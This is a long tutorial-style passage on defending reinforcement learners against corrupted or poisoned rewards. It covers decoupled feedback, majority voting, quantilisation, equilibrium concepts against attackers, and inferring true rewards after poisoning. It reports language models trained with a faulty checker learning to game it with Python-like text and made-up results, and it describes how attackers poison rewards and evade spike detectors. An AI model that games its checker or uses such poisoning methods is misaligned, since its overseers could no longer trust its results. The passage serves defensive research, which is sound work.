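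A high correlation between observed and true rewards also does not protect a learner that always picks the state with the highest observed reward. In the 100-state version of the swap, with readings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the correlation is 0.88, but the learner earns 0.01. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses correlation more cautiously, by training a policy against a set of reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one.

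Recent experiments on language models also suggest that where a checker's errors occur matters more than how many there are. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic problems and introduced faults into the checker that graded their answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that these models' accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes the answers that trigger the fault more common.

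### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In the standard setting, a learner gets a reading of a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the reading is too high, no other observation can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled feedback*, where a learner in state s receives a reading for a randomly chosen state s′. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether it should shower more. The short circuit would not affect the answer, because it changes only what the robot perceives while in the shower.

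The learner can then establish the true reward of s′ under either of two conditions:

- It can observe s′ from at least one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where its designers tested it.
- It can observe s′ from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. With q = 2 and five sources, at least three report the true reward, and the two corrupt ones can't outvote them even if they collude. With four sources, the vote may split two against two. Fewer sources can be enough if they agree. When at most one source is corrupt, two matching reports must be true, since at least one comes from an honest source.

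Once the true rewards are known, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the Bayesian learner's average regret falls to zero. Everitt and colleagues prove that learning the rewards takes a finite expected time, but their bound assumes that the learner explores at random. On a five-by-five grid with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, though a learner that knew the grid's layout would need far fewer.

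*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a practical relative of this idea, *decoupled approval*. The learner draws two actions independently from its policy, asks for feedback on one and carries out the other. The feedback arrives before the action takes effect. If an action would tamper with the feedback, the learner is no more likely than usual to be asking about that action when the tampering happens, so training doesn't reinforce it. This removes a link between the learner's actions and the errors in its feedback, but an outsider can still mislead the learner by falsifying the feedback on one particular action whenever the learner asks about it.

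This form of majority voting also needs honest sources to agree exactly, which noisy ones don't. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) extends the idea to N learners that explore the same environment and report to a central server. An attacker controls a fraction ε < 1/2 of the learners and knows the environment, the honest learners' data and the algorithm. In each round, the server sends out its current Q-values. Each honest learner averages many observations for each state and action before reporting, so the honest reports cluster tightly. The server discards extreme reports, averages the rest and updates its Q-values once.

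After T observations per learner, leaving out constants, logarithms and the frequency of rare states, the error is at most about

1/√(NT) + ε/√T.

With 100 learners, a tenth of them corrupt, and 10,000 observations each, both terms are 0.001. Recruiting 10,000 learners with the same corrupt share cuts the first term to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged. More data per learner shrinks both, because honest reports then cluster more tightly, which leaves a smaller range in which false reports can go undetected. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid an error of order ε/√T, so admitting corrupt sources does add error, but this error vanishes as the honest sources gather more data.

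### Choosing at random among good states

When no second source is available, a learner can still avoid relying entirely on the highest observed reward. *Quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor (2016), means choosing at random among the options that look good enough. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least d, picks one of them with equal probability and stays there.

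Suppose at most q of n states are corrupt, and good states are plentiful in the sense above. At least (1 − d)n states then make the list. At worst, q of these are corrupt with a true reward of zero, so the chance of picking an honest one is at least 1 − q/((1 − d)n). An honest state on the list is worth at least d, so the expected true reward per step is at least

d × (1 − q/((1 − d)n)).

With x = 1 − d and c = q/n, the expression becomes (1 − x)(1 − c/x) = 1 + c − (x + c/x). This is largest when x + c/x is smallest, which happens at x = √c. The best threshold is therefore d = 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees a reward of (1 − √(q/n))².

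For one corrupt state among 100, √(1/100) is 0.1, so the best threshold is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold d | States sure to qualify | Chance of an honest state | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the learner that accepts only the highest reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisation because a designer who raises the threshold will see performance appear to improve until it suddenly fails. The designer also needs a value for q, which the rewards don't supply. With ten corrupt states in 100, the guarantee drops to 0.47, and with 25 it is 0.25.

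Ordinary random exploration does not protect a learner as quantilising does. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem in which one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and all others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. An ε-greedy learner goes to the corrupt state when it exploits, and most of its random actions lead there too. A quantilising learner picks at random among states rather than actions, so it chooses the honest state half the time.

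In many environments the learner can't earn much by staying in one place, so it has to choose among whole policies, and many of these may score highly because of the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore favour policies whose rewards come from many different states. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use, because it requires estimating the value of every policy, and its guarantee can be weak.

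They tested the simpler idea, quantilisation, on a five-by-five grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilisation with ε-greedy Q-learning and with *softmax*, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Each figure is the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps.

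| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, d = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, d = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, d = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 per step throughout, so by that measure it appeared to be doing very well. Quantilisation earned far more true reward with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.32 or more) because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

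The results with one goal tile are harder to interpret. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so choosing between them with equal probability should give 0.45 in each case. The figures for the two higher thresholds are far lower, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain why. The grid also has too few good tiles to satisfy the assumption behind the guarantee, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not test the formula.

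### An attacker who plans around the defence

The majority vote and the quantilisation bound both allow for the worst possible choice of corrupt states, so an attacker gains nothing more by choosing them cleverly. In the 100-state example, the attacker's best move is to make a worthless state show a reward of 0.9 or more. If it hides a good state instead, at least nine honest candidates remain and the learner is guaranteed 0.9. But the learner's draw must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can foresee it will inflate the reward of the state the learner is about to pick.

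A more serious weakness is that Everitt and colleagues assume the corruption function never changes. They list changing corruption as an open question. An attacker that can falsify only one state at a time could still falsify every reading by switching to the learner's new state whenever it moves. The cap q has to cover all the states the attacker ever corrupts, so an adaptive attacker like that of Zhang and colleagues could easily exceed it.

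A small total change to rewards doesn't imply a small q either. Jun and colleagues' attacks keep the total change very small, but they falsify the rewards of every action except the target. In the shop, corrupting one of the two products gives q/n = 1/2, for which quantilisation guarantees only 0.086, even if good states were plentiful.

The attacker might also control several sources. More than half of the readings for each state must then be honest, and a majority overall isn't enough. If 1,000 sources report on an environment but only five cover a certain state, an attacker who controls three of those five can outvote the other two. Maity and Mitra therefore require an honest majority among the sources for each state and action. A seller who can easily open visitor accounts can defeat a vote among visitors, so the shop would need sources that are hard to fake.

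Honest sources can also fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Judged by the majority answer of 100 people, all nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The panel was right 72% of the time, against a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority-vote theorem requires only that at most q sources be wrong, not that their errors be independent. On those 51 questions q would have had to be nine, and a designer who assumed the models' errors were independent would have set it much too low.

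A learner can detect some corrupted rewards because they differ sharply from those of neighbouring states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true rewards change only gradually between neighbouring states, and flags readings that jump. On one of the paper's grids, a corner truly worth 6 shows 11 beside a tile worth 7. An ordinary learner headed for such corners and earned a true reward of 48. A learner that replaced flagged readings with cautious estimates reached the best possible 64, but needed nearly twice as many episodes as one that saw the true rewards. An attacker who knows about this check can evade it by also raising the rewards shown on surrounding tiles, so that they rise gradually towards the corner. This requires corrupting many more states, so the check is most useful when the number of states the attacker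 can corrupt is also limited.

None of these methods helps against an attacker that misleads the learner through its own play, since honest sources will confirm the observed rewards.

### What a defence can rest on

Every workable defence adds some knowledge that rules out one of the two mirror-image environments. Four kinds of knowledge do most of the work:

- A corruption budget, which can also cap the number of corrupt states or sources. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for example, lets the attacker see each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, but gives the learner an upper limit on the number of flips.
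- A known attacker objective. If the learner knows what behaviour the attacker wants, it can work out which true rewards would have led the attacker to produce the observed ones.
- A trusted source, which may be free or may charge for each reward it verifies. The learner must let it overrule the others. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues merely alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one, using the perfect one every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse took every second step.
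- Repeated true feedback. If rewards have no random noise and most readings for each state and action are honest, the median is exactly right, as *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) points out. For readings of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1 and 1, the median is 0.3 and the average is 0.58.

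## Which equilibrium concept applies?

Even with a limit on how much an attacker can corrupt, its behavior depends on its goal, what it knows about the learner, and which of them must act first. Different equilibrium concepts make different assumptions about these factors. A learner that uses the wrong concept may trust the rewards it observes too much, or may give up reward to guard against a kind of attacker it doesn't face.

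A small game is enough to compare the equilibrium concepts. A learner chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new action, which gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Before choosing, the learner receives a report that the new action's reward will be "good" (1) or "bad" (0) this time. With probability 1 − q, the report comes from an expert who tells the truth. With probability q, it comes from an attacker who wants the learner to lose. The learner knows q but can't tell who wrote a given report.

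If the expert wrote every report, the learner would take the new action after "good" and the safe one after "bad". Half the time it would earn 1, and otherwise 0.5, for an average of 0.75. If the learner ignores the reports and always plays safe, it earns 0.5.

### An attacker who wants the learner to lose

As before, u(π, σ) is the learner's expected payoff when it plays π and the attacker plays σ, and v(π, σ) is the attacker's. A maximin strategy is a π with the highest worst-case u, and finding one requires no knowledge of the attacker's motive. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (π\*, σ\*) such that no other π gives a higher u against σ\*, and no other σ gives a higher v against π\*. This concept assumes that each player correctly anticipates the other's strategy but can't observe it before choosing. In a zero-sum game, v = −u, and the learner's strategy in any Nash equilibrium is also a maximin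 strategy.

Suppose q is 0.2 and the learner trusts the reports. The attacker does best by always lying, which leaves 80% of reports true. Trusting them is still the learner's best response, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A "good" report is true with probability 1 − q, so the learner earns an average of 1 − q after "good" and 0.5 after "bad". Its overall average is 0.75 − 0.5q, or 0.65 here. The same reasoning holds for any q below 1/2.

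At q = 0.8, an attacker who always lies makes 80% of reports false. The learner's average payoffs are:

| Learner's rule | Attacker always lies | Attacker always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Do the opposite | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Ignore it and play safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No pair of fixed rules in the first two rows is stable. If the learner trusts, the attacker lies. The learner then does the opposite of what the attacker reports, so the attacker prefers to tell the truth, which makes trusting best again.

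The attacker can end this chase by telling the truth with some probability t. A report is then true with probability 1 − q(1 − t), which equals 1/2 when t = 1 − 1/(2q). At q = 0.8, t is 0.375. The report then carries no information, so the learner can't earn more than 0.5 under any rule. The learner ignores the report, so the attacker can't gain by changing how often it lies. These strategies are the equilibrium for any q of 1/2 or more. The attacker has to tell the truth this often because a learner could use a report that was nearly always false as easily as one that was nearly always true.

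The order of play doesn't matter here. If the learner has to announce its rule first, it commits to ignoring the reports and gets 0.5. If the attacker has to go first, it announces t = 0.375 and the learner again gets 0.5. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the order doesn't matter in any finite two-player zero-sum game, provided the first player may randomise and reveals only its probabilities. A learner with a purely hostile opponent can therefore publish its defence, as long as it keeps the outcome of each random draw secret.

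### An attacker who wants something else

Now suppose the seller of the new product replaces the attacker, with q still at 0.8. In this general-sum game, the seller receives a payoff of 1 whenever the learner takes the new action, whether or not the product is good, and each false report reduces its payoff by 0.8 because of the effort and risk involved.

If the learner trusts the reports, a false "good" report earns the seller 1 at a cost of 0.8, so the seller lies about every bad product. A "good" report is still true with probability 1/(1 + q), or 56%, because the seller has no reason to lie about good products. Trusting is therefore the learner's best response, and the two strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium. The learner earns 1 on good products and an average of 0.1 on bad ones (0.5 when the expert writes the report and 0 when the seller does). Its overall average is 0.55,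 compared with 0.5 for a learner that assumed the worst and played safe.

The learner can do much better by moving first. If it commits to taking the new action after only 79% of "good" reports, chosen at random, a false report brings the seller 0.79 on average but costs 0.8, so the seller tells the truth. The learner then earns 0.895 on good products (0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 0.5) and 0.5 on bad ones, an average of about 0.70.

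The learner must not be able to drop the commitment without the seller noticing. Once the seller is telling the truth, the learner would prefer to act on every "good" report, and a seller who expected that would go back to lying.

### Who breaks the ties?

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy π, and a follower sees it and picks a best response. Let BR(π) be the set of the follower's best responses. The two versions of the equilibrium differ only when this set has more than one member.

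- In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the member of BR(π) that is best for the leader, and the leader chooses π to maximise its payoff on that assumption.
- In a *weak* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the member that is worst for the leader, and the leader chooses π to maximise its payoff in that case.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that the leader's strong Stackelberg payoff is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, and a follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will then give it at least the Nash payoff.

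In the seller's game, the learner's payoff depends on how the seller breaks a tie. If the learner acts on exactly 80% of "good" reports, the seller does equally well by lying or telling the truth. Under the strong definition, the seller tells the truth and the learner earns 0.70. If the seller lies instead, the learner earns 0.54, less than in the Nash equilibrium. The learner can remove the tie by acting on only 79% of "good" reports, which gives up 0.0025 of the 0.70.

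Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that such ties are typical. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the leader's best commitment under the strong definition is unique, and is either a single action or a mixture to which the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. The seller's game suggests why. The learner gains by raising its probability until the seller becomes indifferent, so the optimum lies at a tie. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the follower's best responses to a given commitment give the leader the same payoff.

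The learner avoided the tie with a small change, by choosing 79%. Theorists often defend the strong definition by pointing out that a leader can make such a change, but this doesn't always work. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a defender has one guard and four targets, and can assign the guard only to certain groups of targets. In the strong equilibrium, the defender expects a payoff of −1/3. But because of the grouping, no small change in the guard's schedule makes the attacker prefer the target the defender wants it to choose. Schedules close to the equilibrium secure at best about −2/3, while a quite different schedule secures about −1/2. A defender who relied on favourable ties would therefore overestimate its payoff and choose the wrong schedule.

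A learner whose attacker may break ties against it should therefore use the weak definition. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the best defence this way for attacks on a learner's rewards, observations, actions or environment. It shows that computing this defence can be intractable if the attacker can falsify what the learner observes, but that efficient methods exist for many cases where the attacker can't. A weak equilibrium may not exist, however. In the seller's game, 79% is good, 79.9% is better and 79.99% is better still, but at 80% the guarantee no longer holds, so no percentage is best. In practice, the learner can settle for a payoff slightly below the limit.

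### Not knowing who is on the other side

The learner in the report game doesn't know whether the writer is an expert or an attacker. Game theorists treat this as a *Bayesian game*. Chance gives each player a private *type*, and all players know the probabilities. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy maximises its expected payoff, averaged over the types, given the others' strategies. The equilibria above are Bayesian Nash equilibria, with probabilities 1 − q and q for the writer's two types.

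A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* suits games with several moves. It adds two conditions:

- At every point, each player's next move is the best one given its beliefs at that point.
- Players form those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

For example, if q = 0.2 and the attacker always lies, 100 rounds produce about 50 "good" reports, of which 40 are true. After a "good" report, the learner must therefore believe that the new action will yield a reward with probability 0.8.

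The extra conditions rule out empty threats. For example, a shop might announce that it will close forever if it receives a blank report. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, this threat can deter a seller from sending one. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out because closing isn't the shop's best move under any reasonable belief. But if nobody is expected to send a blank report, Bayes' rule can't determine what the shop should believe when one arrives, so the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice by the analyst.

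Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, study a sender who always wants the receiver to guess wrong. The receiver has an imperfect lie detector, but they find no equilibrium in which the messages fully reveal the truth. In the report game, suppose the attacker writes every report (q = 1), and a detector flags 60% of false reports and 10% of true ones. The learner can do the opposite of every flagged report, follow a random 77% of the unflagged ones, and do the opposite of the rest. It then chooses the better action 69% of the time whether the attacker lies or tells the truth. This raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.60, about two-fifths of the gain a perfectly honest expert would provide.

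*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models a game with many moves, in which an attacker travels across a map towards one of two goals. A defender watches and, at each step, commits resources to one goal or the other without knowing which is the attacker's true goal. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal, so it may benefit from heading towards the other one first.

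In the constructed equilibrium, the defender defends the initially more likely goal with a probability equal to the attacker's new progress divided by the length of its latest step. New progress is how much closer that step brings the attacker to the goal than it has ever been before. An attacker who is really heading for that goal can't reduce the total defence it will meet by wandering, because only new progress counts and it must eventually cover the whole distance.

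The attacker's strategy resembles the mixture of truth and lies in the report game. On a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles, the two goals had prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker bound for the likelier goal stayed on the deceptive path two-thirds of the time. If the defender saw the attacker continue on that path, the two goals were equally likely (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 against 0.4), so the defender could do no better than guess.

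The defender using the equilibrium rule placed an average of 11.4 units of resources at the true goal, compared with 11 for a defender that inferred the goal by assuming the attacker took efficient routes. The difference was larger when the attacker was heading for the more likely goal, where the equilibrium defender averaged 15 units and the second defender averaged 8.33. The second defender did better when the attacker was heading for the other goal, which offset most of that loss. On maps with no obstacles, the two defenders did equally well.

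### Learning without a model of the attacker

All these concepts require the learner to work out its opponent's strategy. A learner that plays many rounds can avoid this by using a no-regret rule, which leads to a weaker equilibrium.

A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over pairs of strategies where neither player can gain, on average, by playing one fixed strategy instead. The players' choices may be correlated, unlike in a Nash equilibrium.

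The link with regret is almost immediate. Suppose the learner has played π₁, …, π_T against σ₁, …, σ_T. Its average regret is the largest value, over all fixed strategies π, of

(1/T) × the sum over t of [u(π, σₜ) − u(πₜ, σₜ)].

The expression equals the learner's average gain from switching to π in a round drawn at random from this record. If both players' average regret falls to zero, neither can gain on average by switching to a fixed strategy, so the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

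The learner needs to see the true payoffs after each round, but it doesn't need to know q or the attacker's motive. In the report game at q = 0.8, a no-regret learner that chooses among trusting, doing the opposite and playing safe will average at least about 0.5 in the long run, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker lies every time, the learner's average approaches 0.65, while a learner that always plays safe still averages 0.5.

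The learner does worse against the seller. Whether or not the seller lies about bad products, trusting it is the best response, so a no-regret learner ends up trusting. The seller then lies, and the learner gets 0.55 instead of the roughly 0.70 it could have had by committing. Its regret is still low because regret is calculated with the seller's reports held fixed.

### When a false belief survives

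Learning can also stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes one way this happens. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. In a broader version, players may be wrong about any consequence of untried actions, not only about how other players would behave.

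Suppose q is 0.2, so trusting the reports would earn 0.65. By bad luck, the attacker writes several of the first reports, and the learner takes the new action each time and gets nothing. It concludes that the new action gives a reward only 30% of the time, whatever the report, and takes the safe action from then on. It receives the 0.5 per round it expects, so nothing it sees contradicts its belief. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB leaves the learner with a false estimate of the same kind.

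If the learner found out each time what reward the new action would have given, the false belief couldn't last. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) states more generally that less informative feedback allows more false beliefs to persist. It also notes that every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, since correct beliefs are never contradicted.

Players can sometimes use reasoning in place of missing feedback. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium does not account for players using what they know about their opponents' payoffs. In the report game, a learner that knew q was 0.2 and the new action was good half the time could reject its pessimistic belief without trying the action, because 80% of reports are true even if the attacker always lies.

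*Berk-Nash equilibrium* covers a different failure, in which the learner sees plenty of evidence but has no correct model to fit to it. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give each player a set of models that it considers possible. A set of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the models that fit best. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of

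ln(true probability of an observation / the model's probability for it),

weighted by how often the player's own strategy produces each kind of observation. A lower value means a better fit.

Suppose a learner is sure that at least 60% of the reports are true but doesn't know the exact share. In fact q is 0.8, the attacker always lies, and only 20% of reports are true. For a model with 60% true reports, the divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.33. For a model with 80%, it is about 0.83. The learner therefore settles on 60%, which has the lowest divergence of the shares it considers possible, and keeps trusting the reports. The attacker keeps lying, and the learner earns 0.35 indefinitely. Unlike the pessimistic learner, this learner has data that contradict its belief, but more data won't help until someone widens its set of models.

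The best-fitting model can also depend on what the learner does. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more revenue (68 against 20). The monopolist believes that demand is a straight line, a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of a = 42 and b = 4.

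If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would have a = 40 and b = 3, which predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller would switch to 10. If it always charged 10, every line that fitted would make 2 look better, so it would switch back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes both prices earn the same.

### Defending a network with the wrong model

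Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to computer security in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. They cite the 2017 NotPetya attack, which many organisations first treated as ordinary ransomware. The attackers wanted destruction rather than money, and the mistaken model delayed an effective response.

Hammar and colleagues study a game in which an operator protects a network of servers against an intruder. The operator sees only alerts, and resetting the servers interrupts service to honest clients. Each side starts with a set of possible models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws a model according to those probabilities and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true. They prove that if play converges, it converges to a variant of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

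In one simulation, every attempted intrusion succeeded, but the operator considered only success rates of up to 80%. Its belief gradually concentrated on 80%, the closest value available, just as the learner above settled on 60%.

Another experiment compared the method with Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks intrusions, on a virtual copy of a 64-server network. When Snort blocked only high-priority alerts, it stopped little honest traffic but let more attacks through. When it also blocked medium-priority alerts, it stopped more attacks but also more honest traffic. The new method did about as well as the better setting on each measure. However, the attacker followed a fixed strategy, and the operator's set of models included both of the traffic patterns that occurred. The comparison therefore shows that the method adapts when conditions change, but not how well it performs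 when every model is wrong.

The method took between 7 and 195 minutes to converge, depending on the number of models under consideration. Two standard methods for approximating a Nash equilibrium took about 15 and 80 hours. Hammar and colleagues caution that these times aren't directly comparable, because the methods compute different equilibria and rest on different assumptions about what the players know.

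### Matching the concept to the situation

The table gives the learner's payoff in the report game where one of the cases above supplies it.

| Situation | Concept | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker wants the learner to lose, or its motive is unknown | Maximin, which is the same as Nash if the game is zero-sum | 0.65 at q = 0.2; 0.5 at q = 0.8 |
| The attacker has a known motive of its own, and neither side sees the other's strategy first | General-sum Nash | 0.55 against the seller |
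| The attacker studies the learner's strategy first and may break ties against it | Weak Stackelberg | Just under 0.70 against the seller |
| As above, but the attacker reliably breaks ties in the learner's favour | Strong Stackelberg | 0.70 against the seller |
| The learner doesn't know the opponent's type but knows the odds, and acts once | Bayesian Nash | As for maximin |
| As above, but the learner updates its beliefs over several moves | Perfect Bayesian | 0.60 at q = 1 with the lie detector |
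| Many rounds, true payoffs visible, and both sides use no-regret rules | Coarse correlated | About 0.5 at q = 0.8 |
| The learner sees only the results of actions it takes | Self-confirming | As low as 0.5 at q = 0.2, where 0.65 is possible |
| Every model the learner considers is wrong | Berk-Nash | 0.35 at q = 0.8 |

The last two concepts describe outcomes that a learner may reach but nobody would aim for. They are useful for diagnosis. A designer who suspects a self-confirming equilibrium should have the learner try the actions it has neglected, and one who suspects a Berk-Nash equilibrium should check whether any of the learner's models fits the data well.

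### Objections to equilibrium as advice

Even when the concept matches the situation, a learner may have good reasons not to play its part of an equilibrium.

A game may have several equilibria. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left, and also for both to keep right. Knowing that they should play an equilibrium strategy doesn't help them choose a side, and they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that the same is true of Nash equilibria in its class of security games, even though these needn't be zero-sum. Commitment also helps, because a follower who can see the leader's strategy doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the leader will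 play.

The learner may also have the attacker's payoffs wrong. The 79% rule assumes that a false report costs the seller 0.8. If the real cost is 0.6, the seller lies anyway and the learner earns 0.54, slightly less than if it had trusted every report. One remedy is to treat the cost as part of the seller's type and solve a Bayesian game, but for Stackelberg games the known methods are practical only for small problems. The Bayesian game also requires the players to agree on probabilities for the types, and *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* questions whether they can be expected to do so before they have learned anything about each other. A maximin strategy avoids the difficulty because it does not use the attacker's payoffs.

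Finally, real players make mistakes and have limited computing power. Hammar and colleagues found that computing a perfect Bayesian equilibrium was infeasible for any nontrivial version of their game. The effect of an attacker's mistakes depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, a learner that plays its maximin strategy keeps its guarantee however badly the attacker plays. In the seller's game, when the learner acts on 79% of "good" reports, each false report lowers the seller's payoff by only 0.01, and a careless seller might not notice so small a loss. If the learner acts on 70% instead, each false report lowers the seller's payoff by 0.10, which gives the seller ten times as much incentive to stay honest, but the learner earns 0.675 from an honest seller instead of about 0.70.

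## How can a learner reason back from a poisoned reward?

An attacker that is penalised for every change it makes to the rewards will change no more than it needs to, so a learner that knows this can narrow down what the true rewards were. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) bases a defence on this idea. The learner considers all the possible true rewards that such an attacker would have changed into the observed ones, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. This is a maximin strategy, with the possible true rewards in place of the attacker's possible moves.

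The defence assumes no corruption budget, so the attacker may change the rewards by any amount. The learner also doesn't need to be told the target policy, because if there has been an attack, the target is the policy that looks best under the poisoned rewards.

### The smallest change that works

Suppose a learner chooses between action A, truly worth 1, and action B, truly worth 0. To get it to choose B, an attacker must make B look better than A by a margin e of 0.2. B starts 1 behind and must end 0.2 ahead, so the changes to the two rewards must add up to 1.2. The attacker wants to keep the attack small, as measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Lowering A by 0.6 and raising B by 0.6 gives a distance of about 0.85, while changing only one of them by 1.2 gives a distance of 1.2. The attacker therefore splits the change evenly, and the learner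 sees 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If the learner trusts these rewards, it chooses B and earns 0.

For a full Markov decision process, Banihashem and colleagues work with a policy's *score* ρ(π), which is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. This puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step. Let R be the true rewards, R̂ the observed ones, ρ̂ the score under the observed rewards, and π† the target policy. The attacker solves

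minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + e for every other deterministic policy π.

A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state. One of the paper's test environments has 18 states and 4 actions, which allows about 69 billion deterministic policies. But the attacker only has to check the 54 policies that differ from the target in a single state, because a target that beats each of them by e also beats every other policy by e.

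The attacker knows the whole environment and edits the table of rewards once, before the learner uses it. The learner knows how actions lead from state to state, so it is uncertain only about the rewards. The analysis also assumes that every policy visits every state some of the time, since the attacker can't create a margin in a state the target policy never reaches.

### Which true rewards are plausible?

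Suppose the learner sees rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and knows that e is 0.2. The true rewards might be 1 and 0, 0.9 and 0.1, or 5 and −4, because the attacker would have turned each of these pairs into 0.4 and 0.6. The learner can rule out 0.6 and 0.6, which the attacker would have turned into 0.5 and 0.7. The plausible pairs are exactly those of the form (0.4 + a, 0.6 − a), where a is zero if the attacker changed nothing and positive otherwise.

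The general version needs one more quantity. The *occupancy* ψ of a policy lists, for each state and action, the share of its time that the policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's score is the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a reward function R is plausible if and only if

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) × (ψ of the target policy with its action in s changed to a − ψ of the target policy),

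where every α(s, a) is zero or more. The sum includes only those single changes that leave the policy's observed score exactly e below the target's. In the two-action example there is one such change, from B to A. The occupancies are (1, 0) for always playing A and (0, 1) for always playing B, and their difference, (1, −1), gives the family of pairs above.

Only exact ties at the margin count because the attacker stops pushing an alternative down once it is e behind the target. An alternative that is exactly e behind may have started anywhere above that point. If one is further behind, the attacker had no need to push it, because a smaller change would have been enough.

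### The best policy against the whole list

Suppose the learner plays A with probability p. Its true average reward is

p(0.4 + a) + (1 − p)(0.6 − a) = 0.6 − 0.2p + a(2p − 1).

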